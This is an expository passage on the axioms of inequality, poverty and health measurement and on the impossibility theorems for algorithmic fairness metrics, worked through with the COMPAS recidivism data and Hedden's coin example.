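The standard indices also disagree. The Gini is 0.22 for the first society and 0.52 for the second, whereas the Kolm index is higher for the first at every value of its parameter. The Gini is one of Temkin's combinations, since adding up everyone's complaints against all who are better off and dividing by the mean and by the square of the population gives exactly the Gini. Bowles and Carlin (2024), in *Axioms and Intuitions about Societal Inequality*, likewise interpret a version of the Gini as the inequality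 that people experience in a social network. Someone who also cares about the size of the largest complaint needs a different measure.

Complaints can also explain why some French respondents answered "equivalent". When the incomes 1, 2, 5 and 6 become 1, 3, 4 and 6, the complaints against the richest person change from 5, 4 and 1 to 5, 3 and 2. The total is still 10 and the largest is still 5, so a respondent who judges inequality by either measure has no reason to see an improvement.

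Inequality can still be axiomatized despite Temkin's argument. In *Complaints and Inequality* (2004), Cowell and Udo Ebert stated axioms for his idea of complaints, measured against the best-off person, and derived a family of indices from them. Wei goes further and calls pluralism about inequality "vacuous" unless its defenders specify its underlying structure. He derives the Gini and a generalized Atkinson index from axioms and presents impossibility theorems for rank-weighted approaches.

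Wei is right that saying "inequality is complex" doesn't help us compare (10, 10, 10, 1) with (10, 1, 1, 1). But a theorem about one kind of complaint doesn't establish how to weigh it against another. Someone who accepts several kinds could define each one and rank two distributions only when all the kinds agree. That position is precise, even though it leaves this pair unranked.

### Fairness metrics and majority opinion

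Researchers have also asked the public to choose between formulas for algorithmic fairness. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019), Megha Srivastava, Hoda Heidari and Andreas Krause looked for the definition that best matched each participant's choices in two settings. Demographic parity, the simplest of the definitions, was the best match overall. It requires an algorithm to make positive predictions for the same share of each group. Explaining the alternatives to participants did not change the result.

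Galen Harrison and colleagues found less agreement in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models* (2020). They asked 502 people to compare models for bail decisions that each treated racial groups equally in one respect and unequally in another. Participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates over equal accuracy. When false positive rates are equal, the model wrongly flags the same share of harmless defendants in each group. Yet for every trade-off, a substantial number strongly preferred each side, a division that an average preference can hide. As with income, the result depends on which options people see.

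Even if a clear majority of respondents accepted an axiom, that would not make it right. Schokkaert and Tarroux accept this but give two reasons to take the surveys seriously. First, a democracy can hardly carry out a theory of justice that most citizens reject. Second, theorists test their principles against their own intuitions, which may be biased if the theorist is a highly educated professor with an income in the top tenth. Respondents who object that a transfer leaves the poorest behind have noticed a consequence of the transfer principle that economists had reason to consider.

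An economist can take the objection seriously and still keep the axiom by saying that the transfer from the person on 5 to the person on 2 does reduce inequality, but that helping the person on 1 is more urgent. Concern for the poorest is then a separate goal, and the dispute is over how to combine the two goals. Respondents who saw only lists of numbers had no way to draw this distinction.

Schokkaert and Tarroux suggest a survey in which researchers first ask simple questions, then show respondents what their answers imply or what different theories recommend, and ask again. This could reveal more because the answers would be more considered, but the explanations might lead people towards the researchers' own theory.

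## Requirements that cannot be combined in measuring inequality, poverty and health

No inequality index can satisfy scale invariance, translation invariance and the transfer principle together. Researchers have proved similar results for survival rates, poverty, and societies whose members have different tastes.

### Proportions and amounts together

Halving incomes of 1 and 3 and then adding 1 to each gives 1.5 and 2.5, which is equally unequal by the two invariance axioms but less unequal by the transfer principle. The same conflict arises with any number of people. Take an unequal distribution with mean μ and a number t between 0 and 1. Multiply every income by t, then add (1 − t)μ to each. Person i now has

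μ + t(xᵢ − μ)

The mean is still μ, but everyone is closer to it. For every k below n, the k poorest people have more in total than before, so the Lorenz curve is higher. Transfers from richer to poorer people can therefore produce the new distribution, so the transfer principle requires measured inequality to fall, while the invariance axioms require it to stay the same.

Dropping the transfer principle instead would not leave a useful index. As t approaches 0, incomes approach complete equality, but under the invariance axioms the index keeps its original value. A continuous index would therefore have to give every distribution the same value as perfect equality. Jancewicz points out that with two people, accepting both axioms can make all distributions equally unequal.

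Most economists drop one of the invariance axioms, which leads to indices such as the Atkinson or the Kolm family. Others look for a compromise. Ebert describes one by Bossert and Pfingsten (1990), who introduced a number θ between 0 and 1. Inequality stays the same when each person's income rises by

κ(θxᵢ + 1 − θ)

where κ sets the size of the increase. With θ = 0.5 and κ = 1, incomes of 1 and 3 become 2 and 5. Scale invariance would have required 2 and 6, and translation invariance 2 and 4.

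This avoids the contradiction because, as Ebert proves, each concept of this kind links a distribution to exactly one distribution with any other possible mean, and to no other distribution with the same mean. Since (1, 3) and (1.5, 2.5) have the same mean, they cannot be equally unequal under a single concept. The contradiction arises only when two concepts are used, one to scale incomes down and another to bring the mean back up.

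The meaning of θ = 0.5 depends on the currency unit, although the value looks like a midpoint. It corresponds to d = −1 in Ebert's version, which means adding one unit to every income before comparing proportions. For annual incomes in pounds, that is almost the same as scale invariance. Anyone who switches to pence has to change θ to about 0.01 to keep the same rankings.

### Survival and mortality

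Suppose that the share of children who survive to the age of five rises from 90 to 98 per cent in one region and from 95 to 99.5 per cent in another.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Survival rates | 90% and 95% | 98% and 99.5% |
| Gini of survival | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| Mortality rates | 10% and 5% | 2% and 0.5% |
| Gini of mortality | 0.167 | 0.300 |
| Gap in percentage points | 5 | 1.5 |

The Gini falls when calculated on survival and rises when calculated on mortality, although both describe the same children. A child in the worse region used to be twice as likely to die as a child in the better one, and is now four times as likely.

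Health economists call the amount of health a person has an attainment, and its distance from the maximum a shortfall. Erreygers (2009), in *Can a single indicator measure both attainment and shortfall inequality?*, looked for indices that give the same value for inequality in attainments and in shortfalls. He derived one related to the Gini and another related to the coefficient of variation. Lambert and Zheng (2011), in *On the consistent measurement of attainment and shortfall inequality*, required only that an index rank distributions the same way in both cases. Their slides for a 2010 talk of the same title argue that Erreygers's condition may be too strong.

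For a single index, though, the two conditions are equivalent, as Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky (2025) prove in *Inequality Measurement for Bounded Variables*. If an index rated a list of survival rates as less unequal than the matching list of mortality rates, replacing every rate by its shortfall would swap the lists and reverse the ranking. The weaker condition forbids this reversal, so the index must rate the two lists as equally unequal. An earlier draft of the paper (2022) stated that the weaker condition does not imply the stronger one.

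Lambert and Zheng show that every scale-invariant index fails their test, as does every index based on the intermediate concepts they examined. Suppose, for example, that survival rates fall by half, from 90 and 95 per cent to 45 and 47.5. A scale-invariant index of survival does not change. Mortality rises from 10 and 5 per cent to 55 and 52.5, which is the same as halving the original rates and adding 50 points to each. Adding the same amount to both rates lowers any scale-invariant index that satisfies the transfer principle, so measured inequality falls for mortality but stays the same for survival. This happens because of the conflict between proportions and amounts described earlier.

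Translation-invariant comparisons do better, because the gaps between people are the same for attainments and shortfalls. If all translation-invariant indices rank two societies the same way on attainments, they all give that ranking on shortfalls too. But when the indices disagree, an individual index can still reverse its ranking. Suppose health scores out of 100 are 10, 55 and 55 in society A and 20, 30 and 70 in society B. With κ = 0.05, the Kolm index is 11.9 for A and 8.5 for B, so it rates A as more unequal. The shortfalls are 90, 45 and 45 in A and 80, 70 and 30 in B. For these, the index is 7.9 for A and 12.0 for B, so it rates B as more unequal.

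A translation-invariant index that adds up a function of each person's distance from the mean passes the test only if it counts a distance above the mean the same as an equal distance below it. The variance does this. Among rank-based indices, the absolute Gini (the ordinary Gini multiplied by the mean) also passes.

Lambert and Zheng prove that, for three or more people, the variance is the only subgroup-decomposable index that passes this symmetry test. They also prove that no index that adds up distances from the mean can both pass the test and satisfy transfer sensitivity, the axiom that gives extra weight to transfers among people with low numbers. The two requirements conflict because a low attainment is bad but a low shortfall is good, so the axiom gives extra weight to transfers among the sickest people when health is measured by attainment and among the healthiest when it is measured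 by shortfall.

Bosmans (2016), in *Consistent Comparisons of Attainment and Shortfall Inequality*, thinks that the test is too strict. His 2013 working paper separates it into two conditions. He finds the first compelling, that the measure used for attainments should rank distributions in the same order as the measure used for shortfalls. He rejects the second, that both measures must use the same formula. Without the second condition, the restrictions on inequality measures disappear. For example, someone who uses the Gini for survival can multiply the Gini for mortality by mean mortality and divide by mean survival. In the table's first column, this gives 0.167 × 7.5 / 92.5 = 0.014, which is the Gini of survival.

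Bosmans is right that a consistent person can use two formulas, but the conversion only turns mortality back into survival. Someone else could start with the Gini of mortality, convert the survival figures to match it, and conclude that inequality has risen. Both people would be consistent but still disagree about the two regions.

Lasso de la Vega and Aristondo showed in 2012 that averaging the two Ginis also passes the test. But whether the measure rises or falls can depend on the kind of average. Here the ordinary average rises from 0.090 to 0.152, while the harmonic average (the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals) falls from 0.025 to 0.0075.

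Permanyer and colleagues also point out that when survival is close to 100 per cent everywhere, there is little room for inequality, so an absolute measure falls almost automatically. They therefore divide inequality by the largest amount possible for the same mean. For child survival across countries, the ordinary standard deviation and the coefficient of variation both fell throughout the period from 1950 to 2015, but the normalized standard deviation stayed roughly stable until the end of the twentieth century and only then declined.

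Their indices satisfy both invariance axioms as long as the bounds are transformed in the same way as the data. For example, suppose the values are 1 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. Halving the values and the bounds and then adding 1 gives 1.5 and 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 3, and normalized inequality is unchanged. If the scale stays at 0 to 4, 1.5 and 2.5 are less unequal than 1 and 3, as the transfer principle requires.

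Whether normalized inequality rises or falls can still depend on which distributions count as possible. For the two regions, it falls from 0.095 to 0.068 if the population principle applies, since the most unequal distribution then has some regions at 0 and the rest at 100. If there can only be two regions, the most unequal pair with a mean of 92.5 is 85 and 100, and normalized inequality rises from 0.33 to 0.60.

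### Who is poor, and how poor

Has poverty gone up or down if there are more poor people but they make up a smaller share of the population? Chakravarty, Kanbur and Mukherjee (2002) ask this in *Population Growth and Poverty Measurement*. In *An Impossibility Theorem on Poverty Indices* (1983), Kundu and Smith combined two requirements about population with one about transfers:

- **Poverty growth:** adding a poor person raises poverty.
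- **Non-poverty growth:** adding a person who isn't poor lowers poverty.
- **Transfer:** moving income from a poor person to someone richer raises poverty, even if the recipient rises above the poverty line.

No index can meet all three. To see why, set the poverty line at 100, count anyone below it as poor, and write P(40, 90) for the poverty of two people on 40 and 90. Then

P(40) < P(40, 90) < P(30, 100) < P(30)

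The first step adds a poor person, the second transfers 10 from the person with an income of 40 to the person with 90, and the last removes someone who is not poor. Non-poverty growth also requires P(40, 100) to be below P(40).

The index must therefore leave a gap between P(40, 100) and P(40), and another between P(30, 100) and P(30). The chain puts the first gap entirely below the second. The same argument applies to any two incomes below 50, so each such income has its own gap, and no two gaps overlap. Every gap contains at least one fraction. But the real numbers between 0 and 50 are uncountable, while fractions can be listed one after another, so there are too few fractions for every gap to contain a different one.

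This proof depends on incomes varying continuously. If incomes are in whole pence, an index can meet all three requirements. One such index raises 3 to the power of each poor person's shortfall in pence, adds up the results, and subtracts an amount that grows with the number of non-poor people but stays below 1. Hardly anyone would use it, because someone 10 pence below the poverty line would count 19,683 times as much as someone 1 penny below it.

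Common poverty measures each violate one of the requirements. One measure averages the squares of people's shortfalls, as a share of the poverty line, over the whole population. With a poverty line of 100, it is 0.49 for one person with an income of 30. Adding a second poor person, with an income of 90, reduces it to 0.25. If the measure uses the total instead of the average, adding that person raises it from 0.49 to 0.50, but adding a rich person makes no difference. The headcount ratio, the share of people who are poor, violates the transfer requirement because it falls from 100 to 50 per cent when a transfer from the poorer person to the richer one changes incomes of 40 and 90 to 30 and 100.

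In *A Note on a Troublesome Axiom for Poverty Indices*, Thon (1983) points out that a poverty index can violate the transfer axiom when the recipient crosses the poverty line. Exempting these transfers from the axiom removes the conflict, but a government could then report less poverty after taking money from its poorest citizens to lift others just over the line.

Another response is to reject non-poverty growth. *Variable Populations and the Measurement of Poverty and Inequality* (Subramanian, 2012) contrasts it with population focus, which requires that adding a non-poor person leave poverty unchanged. Population focus seems fair to the poor, who gain nothing when a rich person moves in. But *On Some Problems of Variable Population Poverty Comparisons* (Hassoun and Subramanian) shows that the population principle, which most economists regard as harmless, conflicts with other plausible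 poverty axioms.

A population of one poor person and one non-poor person shows how population focus leads to this conflict. If the population is doubled, the population principle requires poverty to stay the same. If one of the two non-poor people is then removed, population focus requires poverty to stay the same again. But the result is the original population plus a second, equally poor person, so poverty should have risen.

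Subramanian finds a similar problem in measuring inequality. Some economists want every society in which one person has all the income to count as equally and maximally unequal. Then (0, 1) ties with (0, 0, 0, 2). Under the population principle, (0, 1) also ties with (0, 0, 1, 1), so (0, 0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 1, 1) must tie with each other. But a transfer from the richest person to a poorer one turns (0, 0, 0, 2) into (0, 0, 1, 1), so under the transfer principle they cannot tie.

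### Transfers between people with different tastes

When there are several goods, the natural version of the transfer principle considers everything a person has. If Ben has at least as much of every good as Anna and more of some, moving goods from Ben to Anna is an improvement, as long as she doesn't overtake him. Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, show that this version conflicts with the weak Pareto principle, which requires an outcome to rank higher when everyone prefers it.

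Suppose Anna's satisfaction is twice her bread plus her fruit, and Ben's is his bread plus twice his fruit.

| Allocation | Anna's bread and fruit | Ben's bread and fruit | Anna's satisfaction | Ben's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 and 1 | 6 and 5 | 13 | 16 |
| 2 | 6 and 3 | 6 and 3 | 15 | 12 |
| 3 | 5 and 6 | 1 and 6 | 16 | 13 |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 3 and 6 | 12 | 15 |

Allocation 2 is better than 1, because Ben has given 2 fruit to Anna. Both people prefer 3 to 2. Allocation 4 is better than 3, because Anna has given 2 bread to Ben. But both people prefer 1 to 4, which completes a cycle. Fleurbaey and Trannoy's version of the principle requires the donor to stay ahead after the transfer, and transfers of 1.9 instead of 2 produce the same cycle.

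They prove that the two principles conflict whenever two people in a society have different preferences. In the example, the total amounts of bread and fruit vary. If the totals are fixed, the two principles are compatible for two people but not, in general, for three or more.

Giving one principle priority does not remove the cycle, because the two principles never conflict over any single pair in the example. Anna and Ben have opposite preferences between 1 and 2, so only the transfer principle applies there. Only the Pareto principle applies between 2 and 3.

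If everyone has the same tastes, a ranking can satisfy both principles, for instance by adding up a suitable concave function of each person's bundle. In *Appraising two-Dimensional Inequality*, Tarroux (2012) asked 359 economics students in Rennes about a case of this kind, involving crops and malaria in four villages that were otherwise identical. In two versions of the question, 69 and 74 per cent called it an improvement when a village gave crops to one with fewer crops and the same rate of malaria. Only 56 and 59 per cent approved when the questions did not take into account which village was healthier. These answers support taking whole bundles into account, but the students did not have to weigh this against anyone's preferences.

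Fleurbaey and Trannoy's own solution keeps the Pareto principle and uses comparisons of bundles in a more limited way. They start with a reference bundle, such as equal amounts of bread and fruit, and find the largest multiple of it that society could divide under three conditions: the division is efficient, nobody has less of everything than somebody else, and nobody is better off than now. The larger this multiple, the better the current allocation. The method resembles the equally-distributed equivalent for income, but it no longer counts every transfer between bundles as an improvement, and someone has to choose the reference bundle.

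Sometimes it may be right to disregard preferences. Fleurbaey and Trannoy mention the black market in kidneys, where poor people are willing to sell and rich people to buy. They doubt that we would want to use such information when judging social welfare.

*A consistent multidimensional Pigou-Dalton transfer principle* defines regressive transfers by a ranking of individual well-being instead of by amounts of goods. This takes into account what goods do for people, but it requires judging whether Anna or Ben is better off when their tastes differ.

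### Three tests for a conflict

An incompatibility result, whether about inequality or about fairness metrics, doesn't show what kind of disagreement lies behind it. Three tests can help.

One way to test where a conflict comes from is to describe the same situation in another, equally accurate way. If the ranking changes, the conflict comes from the description. For instance, replacing survival with mortality can change the Gini index's ranking. A designer can then require an index to give the same ranking under both descriptions, or argue that one description is the right one. For example, a parent comparing the risk of a child's death in two regions may have good reason to look at ratios of mortality.

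If rewriting does not explain the conflict, the next step is to **split the word** by giving each requirement's concept its own name and index. When incomes of 1 and 3 become 2 and 5, relative inequality falls and absolute inequality rises, and a statistical office can report both without contradiction. Much of Kundu and Smith's result is also a conflict between rival meanings of a word. The average squared shortfall meets the transfer and non-poverty growth requirements, while the total meets the transfer and poverty growth requirements. Someone planning a relief budget may need the total, and someone comparing the risk of poverty in two countries may need the average.

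If people agree on the words and the facts, and the available options still require giving up some of one goal to pursue another, the conflict is between separate values. Anna and Ben can agree on how much bread and fruit each person has, what each of them likes, and what "equal bundles" means. They would still have to decide whether a more equal division matters enough to override an outcome that both prefer. Giving each goal its own score would help them see this choice but would not settle it.

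Trying to resolve a conflict can turn it into a conflict of another kind. Using the variance gives the same measure of inequality for survival as for mortality, but it removes the extra priority for the sickest, and giving up that priority is a decision about values.

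## Criminal risk scores: fairness metrics that cannot all hold

American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that the program treats Black and white defendants alike. Each side had a fairness formula that supported its claim, and researchers soon proved that no program that makes errors can satisfy both formulas when the two groups reoffend at different rates.

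ProPublica's original article, *Machine Bias*, reported that 61 per cent of the people COMPAS rated as likely to reoffend were arrested again within two years. A companion piece, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, gives the numbers by race. The reporters obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and searched court records for new offences. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted 5 and above as higher risk.

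| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend (false positives) | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended (false negatives) | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

The two sides divided these counts in different ways.

| Rate | Definition | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all defendants who reoffend | 51% | 39% |
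| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of non-reoffenders whom the program flags as higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Share of reoffenders whom it rates as low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flagged defendants who reoffend | 63% | 59% |
| Selection rate | Share of all defendants whom it flags | 59% | 35% |

ProPublica objected that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a high score. Northpointe pointed to the predictive values, which are similar for the two groups, so a judge can draw much the same conclusion from a high score whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica answered that things look very different to people whom COMPAS wrongly classifies as future criminals.

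A group fairness metric requires one or more of these rates to be equal across groups. Error rate balance requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, predictive parity requires equal predictive values, and demographic parity requires equal selection rates. Calibration is similar to predictive parity but applies to each score separately. Among defendants who score 7, for example, the same share must reoffend in both groups.

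Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked COMPAS against most of these metrics. COMPAS is approximately calibrated, and it satisfies predictive parity at the cut-off that ProPublica used and at higher ones, but it fails error rate balance at every cut-off. Calibration doesn't guarantee predictive parity, because one group may have a larger share of 9s and 10s among its high scores. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) describes a way to turn calibrated scores into decisions that satisfy predictive parity. If the scores are slightly miscalibrated, the gap in predictive value between groups is at most twice the largest calibration error.

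### Chouldechova's identity

Suppose a group has N members and a base rate of p. Then pN people reoffend, and the program flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For every flagged person who reoffends, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV flagged people who don't. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

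This equation holds for any program that sorts people into two classes, because it follows from the definitions. If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are the same for both. Their false positive rates must then differ by the same factor as their odds of reoffending, p/(1 − p).

In this example, two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, and the risk score must have a predictive value of 70 per cent and a false negative rate of 30 per cent in both.

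| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged and reoffend (70% of reoffenders) | 350 | 140 |
| Flagged in total (reoffenders are 70% of them) | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 150 | 60 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

The odds of reoffending are 1 to 1 in one group and 1 to 4 in the other, so a person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as high risk in the first group.

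A designer who wants equal false positive rates must give up either equal false negative rates or equal predictive values. Lowering the false positive rate to 7.5 per cent in the group where 50 per cent reoffend, while keeping the predictive value at 70 per cent, means missing 82.5 per cent of that group's reoffenders. Raising the rate to 30 per cent in the group where 20 per cent reoffend is impossible at that predictive value, since even catching every reoffender there would bring it only to 10.7 per cent. If the false positive and false negative rates are both 30 per cent in both groups, the predictive value in the 20 per cent group drops to 37 per cent, so most of the people flagged there do not reoffend.

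The trade-off for COMPAS is less extreme but still large. Chouldechova calculates that the false negative rate for Black defendants would rise from 28 to around 70 per cent if their false positive rate and predictive value matched those of white defendants.

The disparity matters if a high score leads to harsher treatment. Suppose defendants with high scores get the longest permitted sentence and everyone else gets the shortest. Chouldechova shows that, among people who won't reoffend, the two groups' average sentences then differ by the difference between the longest and shortest sentences multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If sentences range from nothing to 12 months, then at the COMPAS rates Black defendants who won't reoffend would serve 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who won't. Criminal history accounts for only part of the gap. The odds of a high score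 are 2.6 times as high for a Black defendant who doesn't reoffend as for a white defendant who doesn't, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusts for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

The identity also shows which metrics are sensitive to errors in the base rate. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its data, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36 to 45 per cent. This had little effect on the error rates, because each is calculated only among reoffenders or only among non-reoffenders. But with the same error rates and the lower base rate, the identity gives an overall predictive value of about 52 per cent instead of 61.

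### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's result concerns a program that flags people or doesn't. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered programs that state a probability for each person, and set three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 0.3, 30 per cent reoffend.
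- **Balance for the positive class:** the average score of reoffenders is the same in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** the average score of non-reoffenders is the same in both groups.

They proved that all three can hold only when the groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction.

The proof is short. By calibration, the scores in a group add up to the number of its members who reoffend, so the group's average score equals its base rate p. Let y be the average score of reoffenders and x that of non-reoffenders. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to

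x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. With base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, x must equal both 1 − y and a quarter of 1 − y. Both hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, so the program would have to give every reoffender a score of 1 and everyone else 0.

With equal base rates, the two equations are identical and many solutions exist. One is to give everybody the base rate as their score, which meets all three conditions but doesn't help a judge tell individuals apart. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone produces the scores, so a panel of human experts faces the same limits.

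### Comparison with the older incompatibilities

As with measures of inequality, poverty and health, each requirement sounds reasonable on its own, and whoever gives one up has to defend the choice. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) recall in *The Pokémon Theorem* that the conflict predates COMPAS. People who studied school and hiring tests in the 1960s and 1970s had already come up with rival criteria for a fair test, and found them to be incompatible.

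The conflict between fairness metrics depends on the data. Predictive parity and error rate balance are compatible if base rates are equal across groups, so one can measure how severe the conflict is in a particular county. Scale invariance, translation invariance and the transfer principle, by contrast, cannot all hold for an inequality index, whatever the incomes are. The clash between the Pareto principle and transfers of goods is more like the conflict between fairness metrics, since it arises only when people have different tastes.

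The metrics also differ from the axioms for inequality indices, which restrict how a formula ranks every possible distribution. Predictive parity is a condition that one program meets or fails in one population. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) finds that fairness principles conflict in a way reminiscent of Arrow's theorem that no method of combining individual rankings into a social ranking meets a short list of plausible conditions. The resemblance is limited for COMPAS, because Arrow's conditions apply to a method that must handle every possible set of preferences.

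A pass-or-fail condition can't show which of two failing programs is fairer. That comparison requires a formula for the size of the failure, and different formulas can rank the programs differently, as happens with inequality indices. False positive rates of 30 and 7.5 per cent differ by 22.5 points. If a stricter program had rates of 4 and 1 per cent, the gap would shrink to 3 points, but harmless people in one group would still be four times as likely to be wrongly flagged. The choice between differences and ratios also arose with child survival and mortality. An optimizer that only has to minimize the gaps in error rates can do so by flagging nobody, which gives both groups a false positive rate of zero and a false negative rate of 100 per cent.

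Describing the same data differently weakens Northpointe's case a little but doesn't remove the conflict. If COMPAS is a program for predicting who will stay out of trouble, the relevant predictive value is the share of defendants rated low-risk who don't reoffend, which is 65 per cent for Black defendants and 71 per cent for white ones. Splitting the word "fair" into "the score means the same for everyone" and "harmless people run the same risk of a high score" shows that the two sides were talking about different things. A newspaper can report both measures, but a court has only one list of flagged defendants, so it still has to decide which matters more.

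### Allowing small gaps

Real tools rarely equalize any rate exactly, and few people would insist that they do. Chouldechova had already noted that allowing even a small gap in predictive value makes many more combinations of error rates possible.

If officials treated a random 35 per cent of Black defendants' high scores as low, all three gaps between Black and white defendants in ProPublica's data would be under six points, although the base rates differ by 12. For Black defendants, the predictive value would stay at 63 per cent (59 for white defendants), the false positive rate would fall to 29 per cent (23), and the false negative rate would rise to 53 per cent (48). But the number of Black reoffenders with a low rating would rise from 532 to about 1,010, and officials would be openly treating defendants differently by race.

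Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) studied such relaxed conditions in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They divided every rate into steps of one percentage point and counted the combinations that satisfy Chouldechova's identity in both groups. They found 3,640 combinations when the rates had to match exactly and 199,314 when they could differ by up to ten points. With a tolerance of five points, many combinations exist as long as the base rates differ by less than 20 points.

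Bell and colleagues also searched five real data sets, covering 16 prediction tasks, for lists of people that a fair program could have selected. For employment in New York, they found suitable lists of every size, whether they compared sexes or races. In Bangladeshi diabetes data, where the base rates of women and men differ by 45 percentage points, they found suitable lists only at sizes between 5 and 10 per cent of the patients. In one set of Ukrainian exam results, no list of any size was suitable, although the base rates of the sexes differed by only 6.4 percentage points. Comparing smaller groups, such as Black women and white men, makes the task harder because their base rates usually differ more.

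This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The search program used everyone's actual outcome to choose the lists, so the result shows that suitable lists exist but not that anyone could train a model to find them in advance. The success with short lists is also less encouraging because selecting very few people keeps false positive rates low in every group, so the gap between groups is small in percentage points even if the ratio is large.

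The three metrics that Bell and colleagues relaxed also don't measure how often defendants rated low risk reoffend. In the example with the disregarded scores, 44 per cent of Black defendants rated low risk would reoffend, compared with 29 per cent of white defendants. Under the actual COMPAS ratings, the figures are 35 and 29 per cent. The new rule narrows the gaps in error rates partly by making a low rating less informative for Black defendants.

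Calibrated scores leave much less room. Suppose the average scores of reoffenders and of non-reoffenders may each differ by up to five points between groups. With base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, the equation in the proof requires an average score for reoffenders of at least 92 per cent in the first group and 87 per cent in the second. With the COMPAS base rates, the minimum is about 80 per cent for Black reoffenders and 75 per cent for white ones. This agrees with the approximate version of the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues, which says that scores can nearly meet the conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

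Matsui Smola and Smola prove more generally that if the data of two groups differ at all, satisfying any finite list of fairness criteria leaves some other criterion violated. This is because each criterion compares one average, and a finite number of averages can match while the full distributions differ. A short checklist may still be adequate, since the violated criterion may be one that nobody has a reason to care about.

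Unequal base rates also limit how close a program can come to equalizing both selection rates and error rates. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the two gaps in error rates must be at least the base-rate gap multiplied by the difference between the share of reoffenders and the share of non-reoffenders whom the program flags. For a program as informative as COMPAS, that minimum is 0.12 × 0.29, or about 3.5 percentage points. The actual sum for COMPAS is 45 points, so unequal base rates alone don't make the gaps that ProPublica found unavoidable. Those gaps become hard to avoid only when the program must also have roughly equal predictive values without missing many more reoffenders.

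*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) concludes from work on relaxed fairness conditions that inconsistency between metrics need not hold back responsible AI. This is reasonable when base rates are close, but it helps little when they are as far apart as 50 and 20 per cent.

Other researchers have instead changed the theorem's assumptions. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes one approach that requires the scores to be calibrated and the decisions based on them to have equal error rates across groups. In another approach, people respond to the decision rule. They are deterred from crime by how much offending raises their chance of a penalty, and that increase doesn't depend on their group's base rate. A rule that minimizes total crime then has equal error rates if the evidence about offenders and non-offenders is equally good in both groups.

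*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that the conflict can also disappear when the outcome is a number. Suppose one type of patient costs a hospital 0 or 2 and another costs 10 or 12, with equal probability in each case. A program predicts 1 for the first type and 11 for the second. If the expensive type makes up half of one group and four fifths of another, the groups' average costs differ. Yet the predictions are calibrated in both groups, and patients with the same actual cost get the same prediction on average, whichever group they are in. This can't happen with yes-or-no outcomes unless the program predicts perfectly, because otherwise the two types must have an outcome in common.

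### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that most of these metrics aren't requirements of fairness. He imagines people split between two rooms, each holding a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. Which room someone is in has no bearing on how anyone should treat them. A program uses the number on each person's coin as their score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. The program uses all the relevant information and applies the same rule to everyone, so it seems perfectly fair.

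Suppose there are 20 people in each room, and the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with 0.75, 8 with 0.125 | 10 with 0.6, 10 with 0.4 |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Selection rate | 60% | 50% |

The program fails error rate balance, predictive parity and demographic parity, even though the base rates are equal. It satisfies only calibration within groups. If the program is fair, the metrics it fails can't be necessary for fairness. If calibration is the only requirement left, there is no conflict to resolve, and ProPublica's figures don't prove that COMPAS is unfair.

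Hedden's argument doesn't show that calibration is sufficient for fairness. A program could ignore the coins in room B and give everyone there a score of 0.5. It would still be calibrated in both rooms, but people holding a 0.4 coin could reasonably complain.

In *People Are Not Coins* (2022), Eleonora Viganò and colleagues reply that Hedden's case differs from ordinary predictions about people. A coin's label describes that particular coin, while a risk score is an inference from how other people with similar records behaved. They think this difference matters morally, so a metric that is unnecessary for coins may still be necessary for defendants. The reply weakens Hedden's argument, because nobody knows a defendant's true chance of reoffending, and the data may describe one group better than another. But it doesn't establish that fairness requires equal error rates, and defenders of that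 requirement still need a positive argument for it.

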